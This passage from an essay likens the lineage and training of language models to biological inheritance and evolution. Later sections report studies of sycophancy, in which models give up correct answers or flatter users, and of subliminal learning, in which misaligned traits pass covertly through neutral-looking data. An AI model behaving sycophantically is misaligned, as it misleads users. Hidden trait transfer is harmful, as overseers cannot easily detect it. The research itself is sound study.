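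Laufer and colleagues compared the labels and descriptions that accompany models, not the weights or the models' behaviour. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, but a licence is a legal choice that training doesn't affect. Children's descriptions were about half as long as their parents', and roughly 30% of derived models had descriptions marked as generated by software. Siblings may therefore match partly because the same program filled in their labels. The study is good evidence that descent on the site branches widely and that developers push descendants in common directions, but it is weaker evidence of how faithfully a model's abilities pass to its descendants.

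Models near the roots of the family trees also account for most use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared the behaviour of 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, by giving them the same 10,000 prompts. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects its content, then measured the distance between two models as the average distance between their answers. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest model belonged to the same family, compared with about five expected from random matching.

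Families became harder to tell apart over time. Later models were closer on average to those from other companies, and when Qiao and colleagues grouped models by similarity, several groups contained models from more than one company. By a different measure, which compared only how each model's answers relate to one another, just 14 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in the same family.

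The families in this study are product lines. Companies seldom disclose whether a new release started from the weights of an older one, so a family resemblance may come from shared data or methods instead of descent. The growing similarity between different companies' models is equally ambiguous. Separate lineages may have adapted to the same demands, as sharks and dolphins did, or they may have been trained on the same text, some of it generated by other models.

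### Weights from one parent or several

No Weismann barrier separates a fine-tuned model from its parent, so the model starts with what its parent learned. The medical model in the example begins with all the grammar, geography and chemistry that the original acquired from trillions of tokens, along with any bad habits. The same weights can therefore produce an ability that is acquired in the parent and inherited in the child.

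Merging gives a model more than one parent. The simplest method averages the parents' weights, so a weight that is 0.80 in one parent and 0.90 in the other becomes 0.85. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, though they found it much rarer than other kinds of derivation. Averaging weights is closer to blending inheritance, which many naturalists believed in before they knew about genes. Blending was a problem for Darwin because it uses up variation quickly. If parents pair at random and each child is the average of two, the variance halves in every generation. Genes avoid this because they are inherited whole, and a variant hidden in one generation can reappear in the next.

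Averaging also works best when the parents are close relatives. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually stay close enough to average well, but averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless model.

### Traits that pass through data

A model can also inherit from another without receiving any of its weights. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, much as a young finch learns a tutor's song. One would expect the student to pick up only what the outputs contain.

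In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from training data that doesn't mention them, and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything else. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal afterwards, the student names that animal more often than before. Cloud's team also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that later work transferred misaligned behaviour in the same way.

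Their explanation depends on teacher and student having the same initial weights. Imagine a model with just two weights, a and b. Its liking for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on 2a + b. Making the teacher love owls raises a by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.2. The student starts with the teacher's old weights and takes one step of gradient descent towards the new numbers. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, the step changes a by

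0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04

Training only on numbers has strengthened the student's preference for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the numbers might depend on −2a + b. The same push towards higher numbers would then lower a by 0.04. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result for students that share the teacher's starting point, and found no transfer between models that started from independent weights.

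Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a steering vector, one fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity. Training gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same trait by different vectors, which would explain why traits are hard to transfer between them. Steering the model OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

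The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When training and testing used the same opening instruction, up to 50% of the trained model's answers mentioned wolves, compared with about 9% before training. Without that instruction in testing, the figure never rose above about 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set.

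In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't require a small added set of weights. They also tested whether teacher and student must be related, using pairs that differed in starting weights, the order of pretraining data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The table shows the results for Pythia models, with the increase in percentage points over a matched control.

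| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures, so it does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them made the effect much stronger among Pythia models but mattered less in the OLMo family, where the median increase was 2.1 points for pairs with the same starting weights and different corpora, and 3.4 points for pairs with different starting weights and the same corpus. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

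Part of the effect may come simply from how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. In Pythia, the random lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect between identical models. In OLMo they retained 5% to 36%, so more of the effect there depended on the order of the numbers.

Whether a trait passes from teacher to student also depends on how far each model's pretraining has gone. In a version of the experiment where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, teachers taken from step 2,000 of pretraining could pass a preference to students from much later checkpoints. Late teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000, so the ability to transmit a trait developed before the ability to acquire one.

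Copying a model's weights reproduces a trait exactly, but passing the trait on through training data can distort it. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that student models sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

A model trained by distillation has two parents, the checkpoint that supplied its starting weights and the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. Judged by continuity, it is a later stage of the checkpoint, but a particular trait may come entirely from the teacher. The Hugging Face family trees would show only the checkpoint as a parent, because they have no link for distillation.

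## What changes when an evolutionary loop is added around training?

Fine-tuned and distilled models start with things that earlier models learned. Some researchers have built the opposite arrangement, in which a network's training is lost when its generation ends. An inner loop trains each network. An outer loop compares the trained networks and settles what the next ones start with, such as initial weights or a training recipe. The outer loop scores each start by the rule

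score of a start = performance after training from that start

and passes on only the start. Training can therefore affect which starts survive, but it can't alter them. Each network then has a development, and its line of descent has a separate evolution.

### Twenty genes and one right answer

The simplest version is in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987), which imagines an animal with a tiny neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one pattern of connections helps the animal, and even a pattern with 19 connections right is worthless. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns, so a random genome has about one chance in a million of specifying the right one. Selection can't approach the target step by step, because getting closer brings no advantage.

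Hinton and Nowlan gave each gene a third form. Besides specifying that a connection was present or absent, a gene could leave it open, as a switch for the animal to set during its life. On average, half the genes in the first generation of 1,000 animals were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each animal had up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches and kept the settings if it hit the right pattern. An animal with even one wrong gene could never succeed. For the others,

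fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − guesses used / 1,000)

so an animal born with the whole pattern scored 20, and one that never found it scored 1.

About three animals in the first thousand have no wrong genes, since 0.75²⁰ is roughly 0.003. One with ten right genes and ten open ones has 1,024 possible settings, and it finds the pattern within its lifetime about 62% of the time. If it succeeds on guess 500, its fitness is 10.5. An animal with 15 right genes and five open ones needs 32 guesses on average, for a fitness of about 19.4. Learning has put a slope around an isolated fitness peak. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

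In the simulation, offspring inherited the open genes but not the settings their parents had found through learning. In the Price equation, learning therefore changes w, the number of offspring, but adds nothing to the transformation term. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. The wrong genes soon disappeared from the simulation, while the same program without learning never solved the problem.

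Hinton and Nowlan also explain why an animal could hardly pass on its learned settings directly, even without a Weismann barrier. Its genes would have to change so that development produced the learned skill, and development is too complicated to work backwards from the skill to the right genetic change. A fine-tuned model avoids this difficulty because fine-tuning changes the same weights that its descendants inherit.

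### Does the learned behaviour become innate?

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that Hinton and Nowlan's original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. They reserve the term "Baldwin effect" for what should happen next, when genes come to specify what animals previously had to learn. In the simulation, many genes stayed open to learning, because an animal with only a few open genes learns the right settings so quickly that being born with them is barely an advantage.

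Fontanari and Santos therefore repeated the simulation many thousands of times, running each one until every animal had the same genome or the right genome could no longer arise. The fully innate pattern took over in about one run in six, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate that without learning it would take over in about one run in 10 million. In the runs where it took over, no open genes remained, so the final population held no trace of the learning that had helped produce it.

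Learning can also be too easy. When the animals had a great many guesses, the innate pattern took over less often, because a good learner did nearly as well as an animal that had nothing to learn. About 250 guesses worked best, far fewer than the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed. Learning also made success less likely if half the genes were right at the start and hardly any were open.

*Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) also found that learned abilities did not readily become innate in evolving computer programs. It paired the programs with a learner that was refitted in every generation and never inherited. On one test problem, programs that evolved without a learner improved their unaided score from 0.892 to 1.000. Programs that evolved with one became less competent unaided, and their innate performance didn't catch up with their performance after learning. The outer loop had selected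 programs that the learner could build on, so adding an evolutionary loop doesn't guarantee instincts. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) similarly notes that having evolution change some layers of a network and learning change others doesn't by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

### Networks selected for how well they learn

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) applied the design to networks trained by gradient descent. eLife published this version with its reviews in August 2026. An earlier version (Midler and Vazquez, 2025) reports the same experiments and numbers.

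In Midler and Vazquez's method, evolutionary conditioning, networks inherit their initial weights. Each network trains briefly, and the program picks the three that perform best afterwards. It then takes the weights those three had before training, adds a little random noise, and uses the results as the next generation. Midler and Vazquez compared these networks with others that were trained only by gradient descent or evolved only by a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects weights without training.

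The first task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained by gradient descent and by the genetic algorithm both reached 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of conditioning, networks averaged only 5.28 steps, no better than the 6.88 of an untrained network. But they moved left or right in agreement with the successful networks more often than chance would predict, which Midler and Vazquez take as a sign of hidden learning.

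The second task was to learn facts about living things, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Conditioning again failed to improve performance directly, over 4,000 generations with 100 passes through the data in each. With full training, however, an unconditioned network needed 1,597 passes to learn the facts, while one from the last generation needed 148. The outer loop had produced networks that started with almost none of the facts but learned them about eleven times faster. Producing them took 400,000 passes of training along even a single line of descent, and the last network in the line inherited none of that training.

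This task also bears on whether ordered stages are a sign of development. Networks trained by gradient descent learned to separate plants from animals first, and birds from fish later. Populations changed only by a genetic algorithm's mutation and selection went through the same order. Networks from the late generations of conditioning learned to separate all the categories together when they were trained. So in this small case, the stages depended on the starting weights, but not on whether an individual or a population was changing. Ordinary language models may go through phases similar to one another's partly because engineers draw all their starting weights from much the same narrow range.

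Accumulated noise, rather than selection, may explain the faster learning. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and every generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would spread each weight by about 0.01 × √4,000, or 0.63, roughly ten times the original spread. Larger starting weights can by themselves make a network like this learn faster and make its learning stages less distinct. Adding the same noise but picking parents at random would test this explanation, but the study has no such control. One of the eLife reviewers also asked how much selection contributed and proposed a comparison without it.

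The journal judged the study useful but its evidence incomplete. The other reviewer pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan had already prevented learned settings from being inherited, and that the method closely resembles MAML, a 2017 technique that adjusts a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task in a few training steps.

### A wiring plan for a language model

*Model Connectomes* (Kotar and Tuckute, 2025) tested an inherited start on language, using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The two loops used separate collections of web text. The outer loop had about 4 billion tokens, and the inner loop had 100 million, about as much language as a child hears by the age of ten.

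The first network in the line trained on the large collection. The program then deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero and reset each remaining weight to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign. The next network started from these weights and trained on the same collection. After six generations, about a quarter of the connections remained. Kotar and Tuckute call the resulting plan of connections and signs a connectome. It takes about 16 megabytes, compared with 248 for the full set of weights.

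They then trained a network from the connectome on the small collection, along with two controls. One control had the same number of connections but with random positions and signs, and the other was an ordinary dense network with random weights. Across four seeds, the connectome network was best at predicting new text and at two standard tests, one of everyday situations and one of general knowledge. The randomly wired network was worst at prediction, so the advantage didn't come from having fewer connections. In an exploratory run, a larger network, cut from 417 million weights to 109 million, trained on only the small collection and matched a dense 124-million-weight network trained on the large one.

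The result shows that a small inheritance can replace a good deal of later data. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because the connectome comes from trained weights. Deleting the weakest connections after training and keeping the signs both pass on part of what the network learned. Midler and Vazquez call designs that transfer learned weights Lamarckian, and this one transfers a compressed version of them. Each generation also has one network rather than a population, so the whole change falls in the transformation term of the Price equation. Kotar and Tuckute say they don't claim to copy the process of evolution.

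A proposal in *Double-Scoring* (2026) would close this leak by evolving an "initialization genome", a short list of settings that determine the range from which each layer draws its random starting weights. Selection would favour settings that tend to produce networks with useful circuits before any training, much as a foal can walk soon after birth. Each generation would inherit these settings but no individual weights from the one before.

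### Passing on a training recipe

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the inherited genome is the text of a program, a few thousand characters long. When run, the program builds a small transformer with random weights and trains it to reproduce the program's text. The trained model then writes out the program for its offspring, and any mistakes it makes are mutations. Hintze describes training as development because the genome specifies how to learn the weights but doesn't contain them.

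In the main experiment, 48 lines of the genome set things like the network's width, its learning rate and the length of its training. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a deliberately poor ancestor, which copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each of 100 organisms received the same budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for its own training and another trillion for each offspring, so it could produce 24. Most offspring were faulty, and in the second to fourth generations only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms could reproduce.

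After 16 generations, organisms made exact copies of themselves 92% of the time. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 working organisms at the end carried both. Each mutation disabled two genes by deleting a line break. One made the network slightly wider, and the other raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00025. Selection had found better settings for gradient descent, which did all the learning in every generation.

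Hintze also tried passing on the weights themselves, with random mutations and no retraining. The organisms played a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Average scores among working organisms rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60% over as many as 5,000 generations, and most populations died out at the highest mutation rate. Twelve populations survived by disabling the line of code that mutated their weights, after which they made perfect copies and stopped evolving. A lineage with a text genome had mastered the same game in 107 steps. But it could mutate its playing strategy while mostly leaving its copying machinery alone, so the comparison doesn't show that recipes always evolve better than weights.

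Training a useful language model from scratch in each generation takes a lot of computation. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, train a child from scratch on text that the parent wrote. After 2 billion tokens and about two days on a rented processor, the child had reached about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that training 100 better children on 10 billion tokens each would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years.

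### Instinct or learning?

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of the mind is innate. Nativists think people are born with much specific structure, such as a grasp of grammar, while empiricists think most of it comes from experience through general-purpose learning. Grimmer argues in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that neural networks have never been a fair test of the two views, even though their success can seem to support empiricism. His reason is that engineers start networks from random weights and write the learning algorithm themselves, which he calls "Stipulated Empiricism".

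His alternative lets an outer loop adjust both the starting weights and the learning algorithm. He derives its goal from a simple account of childhood. Young birds must recognise a series of predators, and each failure carries a small chance of death. If fₙ is the chance of failing the nth test and ε the chance that a failure is fatal, then

log fitness = Σ log(1 − ε fₙ)

Suppose ε is 1%. A bird that fails ten times while learning has a 90% chance of surviving, and one that fails 40 times has a 67% chance. Even if they end up equally skilled, the fast learner leaves about 35% more offspring on average. Fitness therefore depends on the whole course of learning, not only its end. Grimmer shows that this sum is the goal of MAML++, a refinement of MAML that engineers devised to make training more stable.

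Grimmer considers the framework neutral because the slope of fitness divides into two parts, one for changes to the starting weights and one for changes to the learning algorithm. If every generation meets the same predators, evolution could build recognition of them into the starting weights. If the predators change, general features such as edge detection might become innate while the birds learn the rest. Grimmer points out that the two parts don't correspond exactly to the two philosophies, since an evolved learning algorithm could also make every bird develop along a fixed path.

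So far this has only been derived, not tested in an experiment. It is also not completely neutral, because somebody still has to choose the architecture and decide how varied the environment is. Grimmer expects that variety to have a large effect on the outcome.

He also proposes a change to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. He argues that the limit should apply only to the inner loop, because people inherit the results of much more experience. He estimates that experience at 730 billion words (20,000 words a day for 100,000 years), which is more than the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. So the training he classes as development already uses text on an evolutionary scale. But the comparison overstates the information available to evolution, because natural selection acted only on who survived and had children, not on the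 words themselves.

Grimmer's argument for turning training methods into simulations of evolution also applies to his outer loop, so that loop can run on gradient steps with added noise. The two loops could then use nearly the same mathematics, but they would still be different processes because the program discards the trained weights after each inner loop and keeps the change to the starting point.

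### Engineers as the outer loop

Ordinary pretraining has no evolved starting weights, but the rest of its starting condition has a history of selection. Suppose a team trains a small model at three learning rates, keeps the rate that gave the lowest loss and deletes all three models. The team has scored each starting condition by its performance after training and passed on only the best one, without the trained weights, as Hinton and Nowlan's program did. The second of Hintze's two mutations also improved the learning rate. Kaznatcheev and Kording's population of published algorithms goes through the same loop across a whole research field.

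Software can also run the loop. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared ways of tuning a small language model's training. CMA-ES, a search method modelled on evolution, beat AI agents based on language models when all were limited to the same fixed settings. Letting the agents rewrite the training code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with models from early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6. A combination of the two approaches did best. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents revised three public training recipes based on earlier trials and improved all three. People set up the search but didn't choose the trials.

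Human tuning is therefore a narrow outer loop. It changes the architecture, the learning algorithm and a modest number of settings, but a random-number generator still sets the individual starting weights. The architecture does provide some innate structure. For example, convolutional networks process every part of an image in the same way, so they don't have to learn that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. But nobody has tuned a standard language model's starting condition until it begins with anything like a foal's ability to walk. Engineers usually have a reason for changing a recipe, but their changes don't carry what the trained network learned into the next network's starting condition.

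The distinction between development and evolution breaks down when a new model starts from old weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats pretraining followed by fine-tuning as a single iteration of an outer loop with one task. This fits the idea that pretraining provides a starting point for later learning, but there is no reset between the two stages, because fine-tuning begins from the weights that pretraining produced. Hintze suggests that a model might escape the limits of the other designs if it copied its weights and fine-tuned the copy on an inherited, changing set of texts, and calls this "Lamarckian self-modification".

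## What is lost when one training run stands for both?

A newborn animal inherits a genome, which is a record of its lineage that its parents' learning has hardly changed. Its brain separately records what it learns afterwards. A model trained from old weights has only one record, its current weights, and each stage of training alters what earlier stages left there. A model trained from random weights also has only one, because almost nothing came before. Biologists draw several kinds of inference from the two records, and researchers who study a single training run need substitutes.

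### A narrow passage between generations

The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, while an adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. That is why Patel thought the genome must hold something more like a way of learning than a list of connections.

In his comparison, a model of 70 billion weights takes up nearly 190 times as much space as the genome. This ratio is only a rough guide, because developers can often store each weight in 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, and much of the genome probably does nothing. The more important difference is that the genome is tiny compared with the brain it helps to build, while a copied checkpoint is as large as the model and passes on everything the parent learned.

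A pretraining run that starts from random weights inherits far less than an animal does. The code for the architecture and the training procedure might fill a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and nearly everything else has to come from the corpus. At the opposite extreme, a run that starts from its predecessor's weights inherits everything the predecessor learned.

The genome's limited capacity lets biologists rule out some explanations without an experiment. If a skill depends on the exact strengths of billions of connections, the genome can't have specified them one by one, so experience or some general rule of growth must have set them. Finding that a fine-tuned model's skill depends on the exact values of its weights would not show whether those values came from the original pretraining, the latest fine-tuning, or a stage in between.

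### Does the passage explain sudden progress?

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow across many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They argue partly from human history. Evolution slowly produced the human brain, and people then gained new abilities far faster than evolution had supplied them. Training might likewise produce some inner process that improves much faster than gradient descent.

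*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.26 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the population in the same time. If human culture passed on even a ten-thousandth of those updates, the next generation would receive about 126,000 of them. Culture would then accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if a single brain update added no more information than a whole generation of selection.

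On this account, people advanced suddenly because culture let them pass on much more of what they learned, nearly all of which had been lost at death. Gradient descent doesn't lose learning this way, since each step starts from the weights the last one left. Pope concedes that developers usually train a new flagship model from scratch, discarding the computation spent on the old one, but the new model also uses far more. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all its predecessors together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would gain little. He concludes that AI has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover.

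One objection is that other animals also pass on some of what they learn before they die. Young songbirds learn from their fathers, and many animals learn by watching others, yet only humans advanced so rapidly. Pope answers that these animals already pass on as much as they can this way. A finch learns its father's song, but finches don't accumulate useful knowledge over a thousand generations, as people do. This describes the difference without explaining how human knowledge began to accumulate. If that took a particular invention, such as symbolic language, then being able to pass on more wasn't enough by itself, and nobody knows whether AI has a similar invention ahead of it.

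The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises another objection in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope allows that progress could still become very fast if AIs did AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz points out that people do much the same when they work out how to teach their children and prepare material for them, and that Pope credits this mechanism with the jump in human capabilities. Pope expects a smaller effect in AI because he thinks neither activity would suddenly produce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than the last. Mowshowitz thinks that many copies of a capable model, working in parallel at machine speed, could be such a learner.

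They also disagree about whether the jump in human history is evidence that learning systems have a general tendency to make such jumps. Mowshowitz argues that a long, steady history would have been reassuring, so the jump must be at least slightly worrying. Pope replies that culture alone would have produced the jump, with or without a general tendency. If he is right, the jump should not change anyone's belief in the tendency. Suppose instead that someone gives the tendency a 20% chance, is sure that it would cause a jump, and thinks that without it culture had only a 50% chance of causing one. The jump should then raise their belief in the tendency to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%.

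Pope's conclusion also depends on which process we compare to an animal's lifetime learning. Pope chooses training, where little of what is learned is lost, while Buckman chooses in-context learning, which a deployed model normally loses when the conversation ends. On Buckman's comparison, almost none of this learning is passed on yet, but methods that move lessons from prompts into weights would change that. Pope gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat human history just because humans went through it, but he has not ruled out a jump when models begin to keep what they learn in use.

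### Raising a bird without a tutor

A songbird raised in isolation still sings, and any features of normal song it produces can't have come from a tutor. Nobody can do the same experiment with a language model, because without text its weights stay random and it produces gibberish. Researchers can instead remove some of the text or borrow the logic of other animal experiments.

| Experiment on birds | Nearest substitute for a model | What the substitute leaves open |
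|---|---|---|
| Raise a chick without a tutor | Remove examples of the trait from the training data | Whether the remaining data still teach the trait |
| Let another species raise the chick | Fine-tune a model on data meant for a different one | Whether a lasting difference came from the first model's design or its pretraining text |
| Record the same bird at several ages | Compare checkpoints | Whether an early trait was there from the start or learned early |
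| Raise many chicks in the same way | Repeat the run with different seeds | What the result owes to the design and data that every run shares |

A good trait for testing these substitutes is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is preference training, a kind of fine-tuning on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. People often prefer the answer that agrees with them, so a model that learns from their choices should learn to agree. If preference training were the main cause, models would show little sycophancy before it.

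### Dating a trait by its checkpoints

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of models with public checkpoints from each main stage of training. In three separate tests, they counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often its personal advice flattered the user or avoided challenging them. The table gives the percentages for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights.

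| Test | After pretraining | After training on examples | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's opinion (50 is neutral) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters the user in advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

In all three families and on all three tests, the model trained only on example answers scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers.

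These results are evidence against preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, but not evidence that sycophancy is innate. A bird that sang a normal song before hearing one would probably have inherited it. But a model that agrees with users before preference training has already been trained on trillions of tokens, many of them from people agreeing with each other, and may have learned to agree from those.

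The date also depends on how researchers measure the trait. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated a user's influence from the model's confidence. For each multiple-choice question, they measured how far the right answer led a wrong one, then how much of the lead disappeared when someone suggested the wrong answer:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

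where each lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the lead is 3 and the push is 2, the model keeps its answer. If the lead is only 1, the same push changes it. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore be more confident, with the user's influence just as strong as before.

Every pretrained model in the study gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a person who was usually wrong, and it ranked sources in the same order as the models fine-tuned from it. But when a user objected to an answer without offering another, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned model gave up its answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from. So deferring to a claim seems to come from pretraining, while backing down when a user objects seems to come from later training.

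Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that most pretrained models back down when a user disagrees. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. In one of their 240 moral cases, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", had the user express the opposite opinion, and asked for the verdict again. To account for answers that would have changed anyway, they compared the result with a version in which the user made a neutral remark.

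In one OLMo 3 model, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Within 2,000 steps of the start of the next stage, which included instructions and responses, the effect was 59 points. In Apertus, the effect rose from 10 to 27 points during fine-tuning on examples. K2-Horizon already backed down at the first available checkpoint. A model may abandon a verdict more easily when researchers wrote it in than when the model reached it itself, which could explain part of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues.

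### Taking the trait out of the data

Someone who isolates a finch knows what to keep away from it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that removing the source of sycophancy is much harder. They asked models factual questions that they could answer, then had a user insist they were wrong. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after training on examples and 32% after preference training. (Yang's team found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, using different questions and objections and starting from a much higher rate.)

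The preference data contained no obvious examples that would teach the model to back down. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs included more than one exchange. In 11 of those, the user corrected a fact, but both answers complied with a reasonable request. The team then used a measure of the model's internal activity to find the pairs most likely to teach sycophancy, but removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure after removing 30,000.

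The explanation was who had written the answers. For about half the data, the developers had taken every preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model backed down 22.5 times as often as the small one. Preference training moves a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, so it can transfer a difference between the models that wrote them that no single answer shows. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in their students' rates.

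Blank and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the labels. A model trained on this half of the data with its original labels backed down 35% of the time. When the small model's answers were marked as better, the rate was 0.6%. Swapping the labels therefore reduced backing down, which removing examples had failed to do. But the experiment explains only what preference training added, not the 12% rate before it.

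### Exchanging the foster parents

When another species raises a chick, biologists can see which of the chick's habits match its own species and which match its foster parents. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a similar design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on its own examples and on the other's.

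Fine-tuning had previously changed the two models in opposite ways. On one measure of how a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgment of an argument, T5 had gone from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. After the exchange of fine-tuning examples, models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only those examples.

In birds, this result would point to the genes, but in models it points to pretraining, which is itself a long period of learning. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and corpus, so the exchange can't show which of these made their biases different. Pretraining the same model on different corpora would separate the effect of the corpus from those of architecture and size, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

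The result doesn't carry over to every trait. Huang and Cai also recorded which cases made each model back down, and that pattern formed mainly after pretraining. For a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights, predicting the released model's pattern from a checkpoint in its own preference training removed 85% of the error, beyond what its answers without pressure could predict. Predicting it from a model trained by a different route from the same pretrained weights removed only 19%. A general tendency to agree can therefore form earlier in training than a released model's particular weaknesses.

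### What a trait is for and what taught it

A young male zebra finch raised by Bengalese finches will learn his foster father's song. A biologist can trace that song to the foster father, and can explain its function by how earlier generations of zebra finches attracted mates with their songs. Because the two explanations are independent, the biologist can also say that something has gone wrong, since the finch has learned successfully from his tutor but his song may not attract a female of his own species.

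In a single training run, the same score often has to provide both explanations. Suppose a model receives a higher reward when it agrees with users. The reward taught it to agree, and the reward is also the obvious answer to what training selected the habit for. By that standard, nothing has gone wrong. The developers may have wanted honest answers, but their wish had no effect on the weights except through the data and rewards they chose. (Philosophers who tie function to whatever gets retained would accept this result, as with the flattering circuit.)

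Elliott Sober, who devised the classroom example, recovers part of what is missing by distinguishing the trait a process selects for from traits that come along as side effects. He described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves. Only the smallest reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects for smallness, because size determines which balls get through, and green balls end up at the bottom as a side effect. Sycophancy in the experiments with the two Qwen models looks like a side effect too, since the developers wanted better answers and got a model that backed down more.

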